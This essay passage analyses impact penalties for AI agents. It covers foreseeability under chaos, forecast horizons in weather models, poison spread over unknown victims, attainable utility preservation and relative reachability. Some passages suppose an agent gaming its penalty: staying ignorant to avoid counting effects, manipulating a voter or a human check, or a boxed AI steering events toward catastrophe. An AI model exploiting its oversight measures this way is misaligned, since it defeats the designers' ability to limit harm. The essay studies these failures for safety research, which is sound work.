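Even an agent that guesses each event with 95% accuracy can't usefully predict what the sneeze will do. The sneeze starts to shift the forecast only when the agent expects about one wrong guess or fewer in the whole collection. With Christiano's million events, a shift of 0.37 requires 99.99995% accuracy on each.

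Foreseeability can therefore appear abruptly as knowledge improves. If a task is worth at most 1 point and the penalty weight μ is 10, the penalty for the sneeze is 0.0004 points at 99.5% accuracy but 3.7 points at 99.95%, more than the task is worth. Testers who watched the agent at the lower accuracy would have no warning of the change. At still higher accuracy, every trivial act moves the forecast almost all the way from 0 to 1, and the penalty is saturated again.

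Christiano said that a single event is informative only if the agent has nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Wedrifid replied that any information at all about each of them is enough. Strictly, the formula supports wedrifid, because D is above zero whenever every d is. But Christiano answered that the effect falls off exponentially, and that 2^(−billion) counts as "not much". That is the shift when the agent guesses each of a billion events with 75% accuracy. If the agent knows nothing about even one event, D is exactly zero, however well it knows the rest.

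### Hurricanes, elections and limited computers

Christiano claimed that his argument applies to any outcome that is sensitive enough to many different inputs, even if, like a hurricane, it isn't literally an XOR. He mentioned Fourier analysis as the way to show this. Here, Fourier analysis rewrites a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted sum of XORs, each over a group of inputs. Ignorance shrinks each term by the product of the d values in its group, so terms over large groups nearly vanish, while terms over one or two inputs can remain.

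An election has terms of the second kind. Suppose 1,001 people vote, the agent settles one vote, and it regards each of the other 1,000 as a coin toss. Its vote matters if the others tie, which has a probability of about 2.5%, so the forecast shifts by 0.025. If the outcome were instead the XOR of the votes, the same uncertainty would make the shift exactly zero. An effect therefore drops out of the forecast only if the uncertain causes, however many there are, combine in a way that hides which direction the agent's contribution pushes. The capricious voter's breakfast meets this condition only until the agent learns which candidate apricots favour. After that, the breakfast shifts the forecast even though the agent doesn't know how anyone else will vote.

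Yudkowsky asked to leave quantum randomness out of the discussion because he doubted that a safety method could work in a quantum universe but fail in a classical one. In a deterministic world, an agent with complete information and unlimited computing power would have d = 1 for everything. Christiano replied that real agents have limited computing power, and he cited Yao's XOR lemma, a result from computational complexity theory.

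The lemma concerns a kind of yes-or-no question that every program up to a certain size gets wrong at least some fraction of the time. Given many independent questions of this kind, programs of a somewhat smaller size can do hardly better than a coin toss at telling whether the number of yes answers is odd. The answers are all fixed in advance, but for a program that can't work them out reliably, the small difficulty of each question compounds much as small uncertainties do.

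However, the lemma is weaker support than the coin toss. It applies to questions that are hard and independent of each other, and nobody has shown that the events behind a hurricane meet either condition. Neighbouring parcels of air share causes, so one good measurement can improve many guesses. The lemma's guarantee also holds only for programs up to a certain size, so it may stop applying to an agent that gains computing power. More computing power would not help the agent predict a truly random coin toss.

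### Ignorance and the storm

Wedrifid also objected that Christiano had treated the forecaster's uncertainty as a property of the weather. In Yudkowsky's story, the world without the sneeze has a hurricane and the world with it does not. The unchanged "background probability" describes only the beliefs of someone who doesn't know which world this is.

Christiano's own model supports this. Flipping one event in an XOR always flips the outcome, so the predicted difference is 1 in every row of the table, while the difference of predictions rises from about 10⁻⁴⁶ to 0.90. Wedrifid was describing the predicted difference, and Christiano was describing the difference of predictions. Armstrong prefers the difference of predictions, but that choice of measure does not change the size of the storm itself.

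Wedrifid then gave an example in which the agent is not ignorant. An oracle has to say whether a certain Turing machine halts, meaning whether an idealised computer running a certain program ever stops. The oracle works out that the machine does halt, and that this amounts to a proof of a theorem. The researchers haven't realised that the theorem is the missing step towards a new understanding of a detail of applied physics, which would lead to a new technology for producing energy. From what it knows of psychology, anthropology and economics, the oracle can narrow the results down to a few possible futures. It also expects that refusing to answer would probably be worse, because a refusal would reveal how significant the answer is. (The refusal would reveal nothing if it looked exactly like the random failure that Armstrong's design already includes.)

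The XOR model does not describe this chain. If the oracle assigns each of five steps a 90% probability, it gives the technology a 59% chance after a "yes". If nobody would otherwise have found the proof, the "yes" raises the forecast from zero to 59%. Small disturbances make little difference, because people pursue useful results. If a sneeze makes one researcher miss the point of the theorem, a colleague may still notice it.

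Yudkowsky praised wedrifid's example and said that a single predictable butterfly effect was enough to show that side effects don't always cancel out. His own example would have been an answer that predictably leads a researcher to break up with a partner, because nobody could mistake that for the oracle's intended use. Christiano replied that he had defended only the narrower claim that chaotic influence changes the forecast little. For predictable influence, he relied on other restrictions, such as counting only what happens in the next hour.

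The example is consistent with the narrower claim and with the definition of foreseeability, under which the new technology counts as foreseeable. But it shows that chaos doesn't remove all large consequences from the agent's predictions. An oracle that understands people well will foresee large consequences of many useful answers, and the penalty will apply to those consequences even if the effects on the weather are unpredictable.

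### How quickly an error grows

How much of the weather an agent can foresee depends on how fast its initial errors grow. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) gives the conventional formula:

E(t) = E₀ e^(λt)

E₀ is the error in the agent's picture of the present and E(t) the error in its forecast after a time t. The rate λ is the system's largest *Lyapunov exponent*. If a forecast is useless once the error reaches some size E_max, it lasts for

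T = (1/λ) ln(E_max / E₀)

Because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, long forecasts require extremely precise measurements. If errors double every two days, an agent with measurements a thousand times more precise reaches any given level of error about ten doublings, or 20 days, later. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. To predict where a hurricane will be in a year, the agent would need an initial error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the error it can tolerate at the end.

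The same growth explains why opening a window can change the weather while barely changing the forecast. Suppose the agent's forecast of a certain wind speed is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres per second, and opening the window changes the speed by a tenth of a millimetre per second. The total variation distance between the forecasts with and without the open window is then about 0.0004. Ten days later, the window's effect has grown 32-fold to 3.2 millimetres per second, and the standard deviation has grown 32-fold to 3.2 metres per second. Because both have grown by the same factor, the distance is still about 0.0004. Later still, both forecasts spread over the whole normal range for the season, and the distance falls towards zero.

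If the agent had measured the wind a thousand times more precisely, the distance would have started at 0.38 and stayed there until the errors grew too large. In this simple case, how much the agent can foresee of its effect on the air depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the agent's measurement error.

Chaotic consequences drop out only if the agent forecasts probabilities. If it compares a single simulation with the window open to a single simulation with it shut, it will find a large difference after enough time. The agent meant to compare its predictions for the two cases, but it has instead predicted how much the two outcomes will differ.

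### Measured limits for the weather

Errors in the real atmosphere may not grow at a constant rate. In many models, small errors grow faster than large ones, because an error in the position of a single cloud doubles much sooner than an error in a storm system. Each improvement in the measurements then extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed ten days. Meteorologists distinguish this *intrinsic* limit from the *practical* limit set by today's instruments and models.

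Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), estimated both with the main European forecasting model. They ran groups of ten simulations from six dates, first with realistic differences in the initial conditions and then with differences a tenth as large. Useful forecasts of the large-scale pattern currently reach about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days three decades earlier. Making the initial differences ten times smaller extended that range by up to 5 days. By the formula above, a 5-day gain means errors double about every day and a half.

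The example was a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. Fifteen days ahead, one of the ten nearly perfect simulations predicted slightly warm weather there and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were in fact normal or a little above. Each of the ten was almost indistinguishable from a random sample of the usual weather for that date. An agent whose forecasts are this uncertain can no longer predict what difference opening a window would make to the weather. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* lists other published estimates of the intrinsic limit, which range from 7 to 15 days.

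Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged these figures in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For dates in 2020, they compared each forecast with the actual weather and repeatedly adjusted the initial conditions to reduce the error. This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86% across 732 starting times. In a smaller set with longer adjustment, useful skill lasted 27.5 days by the correlation threshold Zhang and colleagues used, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

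The method needs to know the future to find the starting state, so this was not foresight. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that such starting states exist, and say that finding them in time for a real forecast remains an open problem. Even the claim that they exist is uncertain, because the adjustments may partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the gap may come from differences in the inputs the two models accept, but Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments contain information specific to GraphCast.

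Machine-learned models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances affect even the largest planetary patterns after about two weeks. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found no machine-learned model that reproduced this in a physically consistent way. In some models, the disturbances showed no accelerated early growth, and in the others that growth came only from numerical noise.

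*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to training data that leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With shorter steps, disturbances grew more like they do in the butterfly effect, but the useful forecast shrank from 9.3 days with the 24-hour version to 2.0 days with the 1-hour version. The 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its errors have more chances to accumulate. But a simpler system, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, showed the same trade-off. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at coarse steps.

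An agent's world model can forecast well and still be wrong about how disturbances spread. If such an agent compared single simulations, opening a window might seem to have little effect for weeks, but the estimated effect would jump after an upgrade to a more detailed model.

Models that produce many possible futures are a better match for the difference of predictions. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four such weather models against the European physics-based ensemble. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the spread of outcomes grew at realistic rates. The models were worse at reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. This was clearest in one hybrid of physics and machine learning, whose spread at about 400 kilometres started more than ten times too small and stayed too small. The test covered only five days from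 a single starting date, so it can't be used to estimate how far ahead these models can predict.

None of this work shows a forecaster that can follow the effect of one window for a month. For disturbances of that size, Christiano's claim holds comfortably with current instruments. It is less certain how much a far more capable agent could change this.

### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that some limits on prediction apply to any intelligence. They consider a story in which a boxed AI says something that slightly alters a listener's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. They call such a plan ridiculous because a chaotic process somewhere along the chain would make the next step unpredictable. More thought would not help,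 because the AI lacks a sufficiently exact measurement of the present.

Heninger gives the example of a ball bouncing between three round pins on a frictionless pinball table. If the pins have a radius of 2 centimetres and stand 5 centimetres apart, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's path by at least 5. An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than a pin's radius. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from setting the ball's starting position and speed with much less uncertainty than the example starts with, so no player can plan a thirteenth bounce.

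Chaos might similarly limit predictions of human behaviour. According to AI Impacts, the Lyapunov time of chaotic activity in neurons, the time in which an error grows by a factor of e, is typically less than a second. Even an excellent copy of a voter's brain would therefore soon diverge from the original wherever that activity matters. But according to the same page, some of the relevant brain processes are not chaotic, and others have predictable statistics. The oracle in wedrifid's example needs only the statistics. It can predict that physicists will tend to follow up useful theorems without predicting any one physicist's thoughts at a given moment.

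Commenters on Heninger's argument objected that predicting a system and controlling it are different problems. Heninger himself notes that expert pinball players do well by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable. Engineers use fast, repeated corrections to confine turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors, although nobody could predict the plasma's motion far ahead. Instability even helps the controller in one respect, because a small, well-timed push has a large effect.

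Frequent correction can keep errors small even in a chaotic system. If errors double every two days and the agent corrects its course daily, an error grows by a factor of only 1.41 before the next correction. The agent can continue for a year without needing a forecast longer than a day, provided that it can measure the system and push it hard enough. Without corrections, the same error would double more than 180 times over that year. AI Impacts accepts that such control is sometimes possible, and gives the example of partly controlling the weather by cloud seeding, with inputs that have to change every day.

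This limits how much protection chaos gives a designer. An agent that could steer a hurricane could foresee that the hurricane will strike region 17 without knowing its route. Armstrong's penalty would register the strike, since it compares everything the agent does with a world in which the agent is off. A penalty calculated separately for each push, on the assumption that the agent does nothing afterwards, could miss most of the effect. Without later pushes, the effect of an early push would disappear into the ordinary uncertainty of the weather within a few weeks, and only the last pushes before landfall would noticeably change the forecast.

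## Does the agent's ignorance excuse it, and whose predictions should count?

A penalty on foreseeable consequences excuses an agent for effects it fails to predict. This seems fair for a hurricane that nobody could have traced to an open window, but it is harder to accept for Yudkowsky's example of a poison whose victims are unknown.

### Poison with unknown victims

Suppose an agent is cleaning a factory's tanks and could save time by draining them into a river that supplies a town of 10,000 people with drinking water. The agent correctly estimates that each resident would have one chance in 10,000 of dying from the chemical within a year, independently of the others. It therefore expects that draining the tanks would cause one death, but it can't predict who would die.

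The forecast for each resident moves by only 0.0001. If nobody in the town would otherwise have died that year, the chance of no deaths falls from 1 to 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37, so the forecast of the town's death count moves by about 0.63. But about 100 people might die in a town of that size in an ordinary year. If the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of rare, independent events, its standard deviation is about 10. One more expected death shifts the distribution by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the total variation distance between the forecasts with and without the added risk is only about 0.04.

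The table adds a case in which the agent poisons one particular person, who would otherwise certainly have lived.

| What the penalty compares | One known victim, no other deaths | Unknown victims, no other deaths | Unknown victims, about 100 other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any one person's chance of dying | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 1 | 0.63 | almost 0 |
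| Total variation distance for the number of deaths | 1 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against the measure in the top row. Spreading the same expected harm over 10,000 people makes the penalty 10,000 times smaller. If the weight μ is 1, the agent will drain the tanks for any gain in task utility above 0.0001. Total variation does better in a town with no other deaths, but it misses most of the harm once ordinary deaths are included.

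Listing every resident's fate separately does not help. If all the residents face the same risk, a list of who lived and who died gives no more evidence about the poison than the number of deaths does, so the distance is still about 0.04. Adding causes of death to the list helps more. If nobody would otherwise have died of this chemical, the forecast for deaths from it moves by 0.63 however many people die of other things. A variable for the chemical's concentration in the river would move by 1, because the agent knows it is draining the tanks, but that variable would also move by 1 for a harmless dye.

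The expected number of deaths rises by 1 in every column. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula with many utility functions measures this kind of change if one of those functions counts deaths. The earth mover's distance between the two forecasts for the yearly count is also 1, because the poison moves the whole distribution up by an average of one death. Both measures therefore penalize the agent even if it doesn't know the victim's name.

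Both measures still depend on the designers' choices. If their utility function is the share of residents who survive, which ranges from 0 to 1, one expected death changes the score by only 0.0001, and μ has to be correspondingly larger. Expected harms and benefits can also cancel out in the total. If the agent poisons one town and makes a dangerous road in another safer, it might cause one expected death and prevent one, leaving the total unchanged.

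The designers could prevent this by adding up the sizes of the changes in each person's risk, which gives 1 for the poison alone and 2 for the poison and the road together. But this sum is hard to estimate. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 simulations of the town with the poison and 1,000 without it. Random variation between the two sets would produce a sum of about 35 even if the chemical were harmless, which is far larger than the poison's true value of 1. The same simulations would estimate the change in the total number of deaths with a standard error of about 0.45.

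A suitable choice of variables and distance can therefore compensate for ignorance about *who* will be hurt, but not about *whether* anyone will be, and it makes estimation somewhat harder. If the agent is certain that the chemical is harmless, all four rows of the table are zero. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the chemical is as dangerous as described, the expected number of deaths rises by 0.01, a hundredth of the correct figure.

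### An agent whose model is wrong

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that mistakes of this kind would be less dangerous than they appear. His post *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an action for changing, for better or worse, how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The agent calculates these changes with its own model, so errors in the model make the penalty inaccurate.

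In the discussion under the post, Turner suggested keeping unintelligent agents away from opportunities to have a very high impact. He argued that an agent able to construct a high-impact plan on purpose must already have a model rich enough to predict the plan's consequences, so the penalty would apply to the plan.

Turner's argument is convincing when the plan depends on the impact, as in the lightning strike. An agent that seeks power to pursue its goal better has to predict that it will gain power. AUP is designed partly to discourage agents from gaining power, so the argument covers a central case.

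But a plan can work even if the agent's model is wrong about the plan's side effects. To finish the job quickly, the agent at the factory needs to know that opening a valve will empty the tanks. It doesn't need to know that a town downstream drinks the water, or what the chemical does to people. The argument is weakest for side effects like these, which designers can't list beforehand and which are largely why they add an impact penalty.

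Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, raised several other problems in the same discussion. Even an agent with a good model will probably make at least one error if it runs for long enough. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and seriously misjudges one in 100,000, and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of making at least one serious error within a year.

Filan considered accidents and natural disasters a stronger objection. One of the agent's actuators, the parts it uses to move things, might malfunction, or an earthquake on the San Andreas fault might disrupt the work of the engineers supervising it. An action might also have a consequence that the agent had correctly judged unlikely. None of these events requires anyone to plan a high-impact act, so Turner's argument does not rule them out.

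A good model can assign probabilities to many of these events, and the penalty can count the risk before the agent acts. Filan was more concerned with what the agent does after such an event happens.

### Stopping or repairing

AUP compares each action with waiting, starting from the current state of the world. Filan objected that if something has already gone badly wrong, the penalty gives the agent no incentive to fix it and may discourage it from doing so.

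This is easier to see with a simpler penalty that counts the objects an action changes. Suppose the laundry robot's arm jerks and breaks a water pipe, and the water will ruin 20 objects unless someone closes the valve. If the baseline is what would happen if the robot stood still from now on, the 20 objects are ruined in the baseline, so standing still has a penalty of 0 and closing the valve has a penalty of 20 for saving them. If the baseline is instead a house in which the robot never acted, standing still has a penalty of 20 and closing the valve has almost none.

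Filan compared this with a problem in teaching robots to walk by imitation. A robot that makes a small copying error ends up in a position its teacher was rarely in, where it has fewer examples to copy and makes larger mistakes. Robots trained to maximise a reward for walking are supposed to recover better. Filan claimed only that AUP leaves errors in place, not that it makes them grow as imitation can. He preferred methods that tend to correct errors, such as comparing the world with its starting state or with a history in which the agent never acted.

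Turner replied that the agent should stop after a modelling error. If people are moving to shut the agent down because it has done something bad, its model was not good enough to predict that they would object. The model is probably still wrong, so there is little reason to trust the agent to repair the damage. In the flooded house, the robot might mistake the gas valve for the water valve. An agent with an incentive to undo its effects could also keep doing and undoing things indefinitely, whereas an AUP agent would do nothing and let people clean up.

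Filan agreed that an agent should not use a broken part of its model to repair the damage, but pointed out that people might take a while to shut it down if they didn't understand what had happened. He also thought many errors had other causes, including earthquakes and unlikely consequences of reasonable actions, and that the agent should try to help in those cases.

A short calculation shows how far each of them is right. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the robot's model of the house is badly wrong. The robot puts a basket on a shelf, which collapses. Its model had given this a 1% chance, but with a badly wrong model the true chance would have been 50%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is badly wrong is now

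(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

If the model had assigned the collapse a probability of only one in 10,000, the probability that the model is badly wrong would be 99%. Unexpected damage from the agent's own actions is therefore a good reason to distrust its model, as Turner says. An earthquake is equally likely whether or not the robot understands shelves, so the probability that the model is badly wrong stays at 2%, and the robot has no new reason to avoid closing a valve.

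The agent also has to warn people when it stops. If the agent at the factory realises its mistake and merely stands idle, the residents will go on drinking the water. But a warning may count as impact. Filan argued that an AUP agent would not tell people about a natural disaster if it expected them to solve the problem only if told, because telling them would then have a large effect. Turner disagreed, and expected AUP agents to prevent natural disasters that would not disable the agents themselves. He also relied on a separate incentive for the agent to act in ways people approve of. Designers could exempt warnings from the penalty, as Armstrong and Levinstein exempt an intended message, but the penalty would then not restrict their content.

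In Turner's post, the agent carries past penalties over into every new plan that involves doing anything, to make it stop. Without this, an agent that expects each press of a button to use up a fifth of its allowed impact would never plan more than five presses, but if the presses kept failing, it could make a fresh plan each time and go on pressing indefinitely, at least until its model changed. However, the agent carries over only the impact it counted at the time. If it drained the tanks thinking the chemical was harmless, it would carry over a penalty close to zero. Turner suggested in the discussion that the agent might recalculate its past impacts, but noted that this could also restore its ability to act after it had stopped.

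### Choosing a predictor

These problems arise because the agent's own forecasts determine which consequences count. Designers could base the penalty on other forecasts, and a different kind of ignorance would excuse the agent under each one.

| Predictor | Effects it leaves out | Can anyone compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | Effects that the agent misunderstands | Yes |
| An ideal reasoner with complete information | None, so butterfly effects count too | No |
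| An ideal reasoner with the agent's information | Effects that this information does not reveal | No, though the agent can estimate its conclusions |
| A separate model | Effects that this model misunderstands, including some that the agent may foresee | Yes, at extra cost |
| Human judgement learned from examples | Effects that people do not notice or understand | Yes, combined with a model that predicts outcomes |

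The agent's own model is the obvious starting point because the agent already needs it to choose actions. The penalty can then count any effect that the agent uses its predictions to bring about. The model's limits usefully prevent the agent from predicting small, inadvertent effects, but they also prevent it from predicting large effects that it has misunderstood. The agent may also have a reason to stay ignorant if learning about an effect would raise its penalty.

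Even the phrase "the agent's own model" needs defining. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an agent may do part of its prediction outside the component its designers consider its probability estimator. For example, the software that prepares its camera images might remove anything floating in the river before the images reach the estimator. Changing that software could then change the penalty, even if the estimator and the formula for R stayed the same.

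What counts as impact can also change as the agent learns. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone who loses their religious faith and may then stop regarding private blasphemy as very high-impact. Similarly, an agent that adopts a more accurate model might stop representing something people still care about, and the penalty would then omit effects on it.

### The ideal predictor

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula for undetectability uses the agent's estimate of what an ideal forecaster, P, would conclude. If P has complete information about the present, the agent expects P to know which residents the chemical would kill. The 100 other deaths no longer hide the effect, because P can compare the exact lists of deaths with and without the chemical. The agent therefore assigns a probability of about 0.63 to the two lists differing.

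But as with the hurricane, a forecaster with complete information also counts chaotic effects. Naiff and Goel describe how lifting a finger could alter the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds, and so cause a different person to be born. The penalty may then be about the same for lifting a finger as for draining the tanks.

A better standard might be what an ideal reasoner could predict from the agent's information alone. This reasoner would have unlimited time to think but no extra measurements of the air, so it could not predict most butterfly effects. Suppose the agent has a database of chemical test results but hasn't noticed that two of them together prove that the tanks' contents are toxic. The ideal reasoner would notice, so this standard excuses the agent for lacking evidence but not for failing to draw conclusions from the evidence it has.

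Nobody can run such a reasoner, so the agent has to estimate its conclusions, and those estimates will include some of the agent's own errors. If the agent is certain that the chemical is harmless, it will also be certain that the ideal reasoner agrees. The standard makes more difference when the agent knows that it is unsure. Suppose the agent thinks a water additive is equally likely to cause one death or prevent one, and the ideal reasoner could tell which from the available evidence. The agent expects the same number of deaths with or without the additive, so a penalty on the change in its own forecast is 0. But it knows that the ideal reasoner would predict either one more death or one fewer. The change has size 1 either way, so a penalty based on the ideal reasoner's forecast would discourage using the additive.

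### A separate model

A separate model is a more practical way to correct the agent's mistakes. Designers could give it a toxicology database that the agent lacks, run it for longer on each prediction, and keep it fixed while the agent learns. It needs the agent's plan as input, since it has to predict what would happen if the agent carried that plan out.

The separate model's forecasts may still miss effects that the agent foresees. If only the agent has worked out how apricots affect the capricious voter, a penalty based on the separate model alone won't apply when the agent deliberately manipulates that voter. A stronger separate model reduces this problem, but designers would need to keep it ahead of the agent in every area where the agent might find an unusual way to affect the world.

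A penalty could use whichever of the two forecasts shows the larger change. Naiff and Goel suggest a similar rule for combining different people's judgements, under which an act counts as high impact if it is high impact for any of them. Suppose the agent and the separate model each miss 10% of serious side effects. If their errors are independent, together they will miss only 1%. But two models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. If the separate model misses 80% of the effects that the agent misses, together they will still miss 8%.

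This rule also produces more false alarms. If two models each wrongly flag 10% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent, together they will flag 19%. Naiff and Goel prefer this kind of error because overestimating impact reduces performance rather than safety. The loss can still be serious, because designers have a reason to lower μ if the agent is too cautious to be useful.

### Human judgement

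More accurate forecasts also reveal effects that nobody minds. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that discovers it has slightly unbalanced the Earth and can estimate that this will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The orbital change is foreseeable, so the foreseeability rule doesn't exclude it, and something else has to determine which foreseeable changes matter.

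Naiff and Goel propose learning this from people. Raters would judge how much impact various outcomes have, and a model would learn to reproduce their judgements. Naiff and Goel recommend doing this once the agent has a world model, so that it can connect its actions to outcomes and those outcomes to the ratings. One option is to train a separate impact classifier, which would leave the world model unchanged.

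They expect people to agree more about impact than about values. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact but disagree about whether it is good. A learned measure also needs to be accurate only for low-impact actions, as long as it classifies high-impact ones as outside that range. It doesn't need to rank two catastrophes correctly.

However, the raters judge the outcomes they are shown. If the agent's world model predicts clean water after the tanks have been drained, people will rate that outcome as harmless, and a model that accurately reproduces their judgement will too. Human ratings can correct an agent that gives too much weight to planetary orbits, but they can't by themselves correct its mistaken predictions about chemistry.

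If people instead rate actions directly, the classifier may learn what they foresee. This would probably exclude butterfly effects, but also poisons that people can't smell and dangers that only an expert would recognise. Naiff and Goel mention in another context that an agent may know of long-term effects that its human overseers don't foresee. They also warn that a model may learn to manipulate the check and exploit its errors.

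Learned human judgement is therefore more useful for deciding which changes matter than for predicting them. A sensible approach would combine the agent's forecasts with those of a separate model, then weight the predicted changes by human ratings. It would still miss any effect that neither the agent nor the separate model predicts.

### What someone should have foreseen

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how United States negligence law should apply when autonomous AI agents injure people. In deciding whether a defendant was careless, juries consider what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. Courts try to keep hindsight out of this judgment. But the standard covers what the defendant should have known at the time as well as what they did know, so a defendant isn't excused simply because they failed to think about the harm.

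The exact injury usually does not have to be foreseeable at this stage. In an example Abungu repeats, two friends drink equally heavily and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The damages differ, but the friends are equally negligent, because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Neither driver could have said beforehand who might be hurt. By the same reasoning, not knowing who would be harmed does not excuse a factory owner who poisons a river.

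The law limits how far this responsibility extends. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a package of fireworks fall and explode, injuring a bystander some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty of care, because nobody could reasonably have predicted that the guard's act would harm her. Harm to people who drink from the river is easier to foresee, even if each has only a small chance of dying.

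Abungu is mainly concerned with developers who argue that they could not have predicted a particular failure because their systems are opaque. In one hypothetical case, a hospital's AI agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer might claim that nobody could have foreseen the error. Abungu answers that the systems are opaque partly because developers chose to favour accuracy and efficiency over models that are easier to interpret and predict. Courts should therefore treat personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as a foreseeable category when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care.

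This reasoning partly applies to impact penalties. Designers who give an agent a crude world model have chosen some of its ignorance, and should not treat the resulting low penalty as evidence of low impact. The "should have known" standard also resembles asking what an ideal reasoner would predict from the agent's information, although the law requires reasonable care rather than perfect reasoning.

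But a court judges a developer after someone has been hurt, with evidence about what happened and a jury to decide what was reasonable. An agent has to calculate its penalty before every action, when no injury has yet revealed its mistake. To apply a standard of what it should have foreseen, it would need a better predictor than the one it has. Courts can also compare a human defendant with a reasonable person, but nobody knows what a reasonable superhuman agent would foresee.

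Abungu's broad category works because it decides only whether a duty exists. The injured person still has to show that the developer was careless and that this carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury, and juries consider the details of the case at both stages. An impact penalty has no later stages to separate careful actions from careless ones. If it counted every injury a malfunction might conceivably cause, carrying the laundry would fall into the same category as draining the tanks. Telling them apart would require estimating how likely and how severe each injury was, which would again depend on someone's forecast.

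## How do reinforcement learning agents compute the consequences they are penalised for?

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty requires forecasts of billions of variables, which no working agent makes. The reinforcement learning methods that researchers have built and tested forecast only what the agent itself will still be able to do. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any future that contains the vase, so its options shrink even if nobody has listed vases as important. The two best-known penalties of this kind are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP).

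### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. If the robot is sure to get there in three steps and γ is 0.95, the reachability is 0.95³, or about 0.86. If it can never get there, the reachability is 0. When γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and the reachability is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y.

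The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b:

d(s, b) = average over all states x of max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

For each state x, the agent calculates how much harder x is to reach from the current state s than from the baseline state b. If x is easier to reach from s, the difference counts as 0.

Suppose a hall has three places where a robot can stand and one vase, which is either whole or broken. That makes six states. With γ at 1 and the vase whole, the robot can reach all six. Breaking the vase makes three of them unreachable, so the penalty is 3/6, or 0.5. Walking across the hall incurs no penalty, because the robot can walk back.

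Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to penalise breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, and it does, but in this example each further vase soon adds very little. Because each vase doubles the number of states, breaking one halves the number still reachable. The penalty for breaking k vases is therefore 1 − 2^(−k), which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. Breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

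The penalty depends on what the agent can foresee because the agent has to estimate R. In the experiments, the agent began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, then recorded the routes it found. It is therefore penalised for losing access to a state only if it already knew a route there. For example, a robot that has never found its way into the cellar can brick up the cellar door without any penalty for the rooms behind it.

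### Attainable utility preservation

AUP measures impact using goals instead of states. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the agent auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that it doesn't pursue. For each one, the agent learns a *Q-value*, Q(s, a), the total discounted reward it can expect for that goal if it takes action a in state s and then pursues the goal as well as possible. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, so with γ at 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20.

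The penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the null action. The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward and λ is the penalty's weight. SCALE is usually the sum of the Q-values for the null action, so the penalty becomes a fraction of what the agent could have attained after waiting one step. If an action ends the episode, nothing more is attainable and the fraction is 1. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for a goal that ends the episode therefore receives 1 − λ, and never finishes if λ is above 1.

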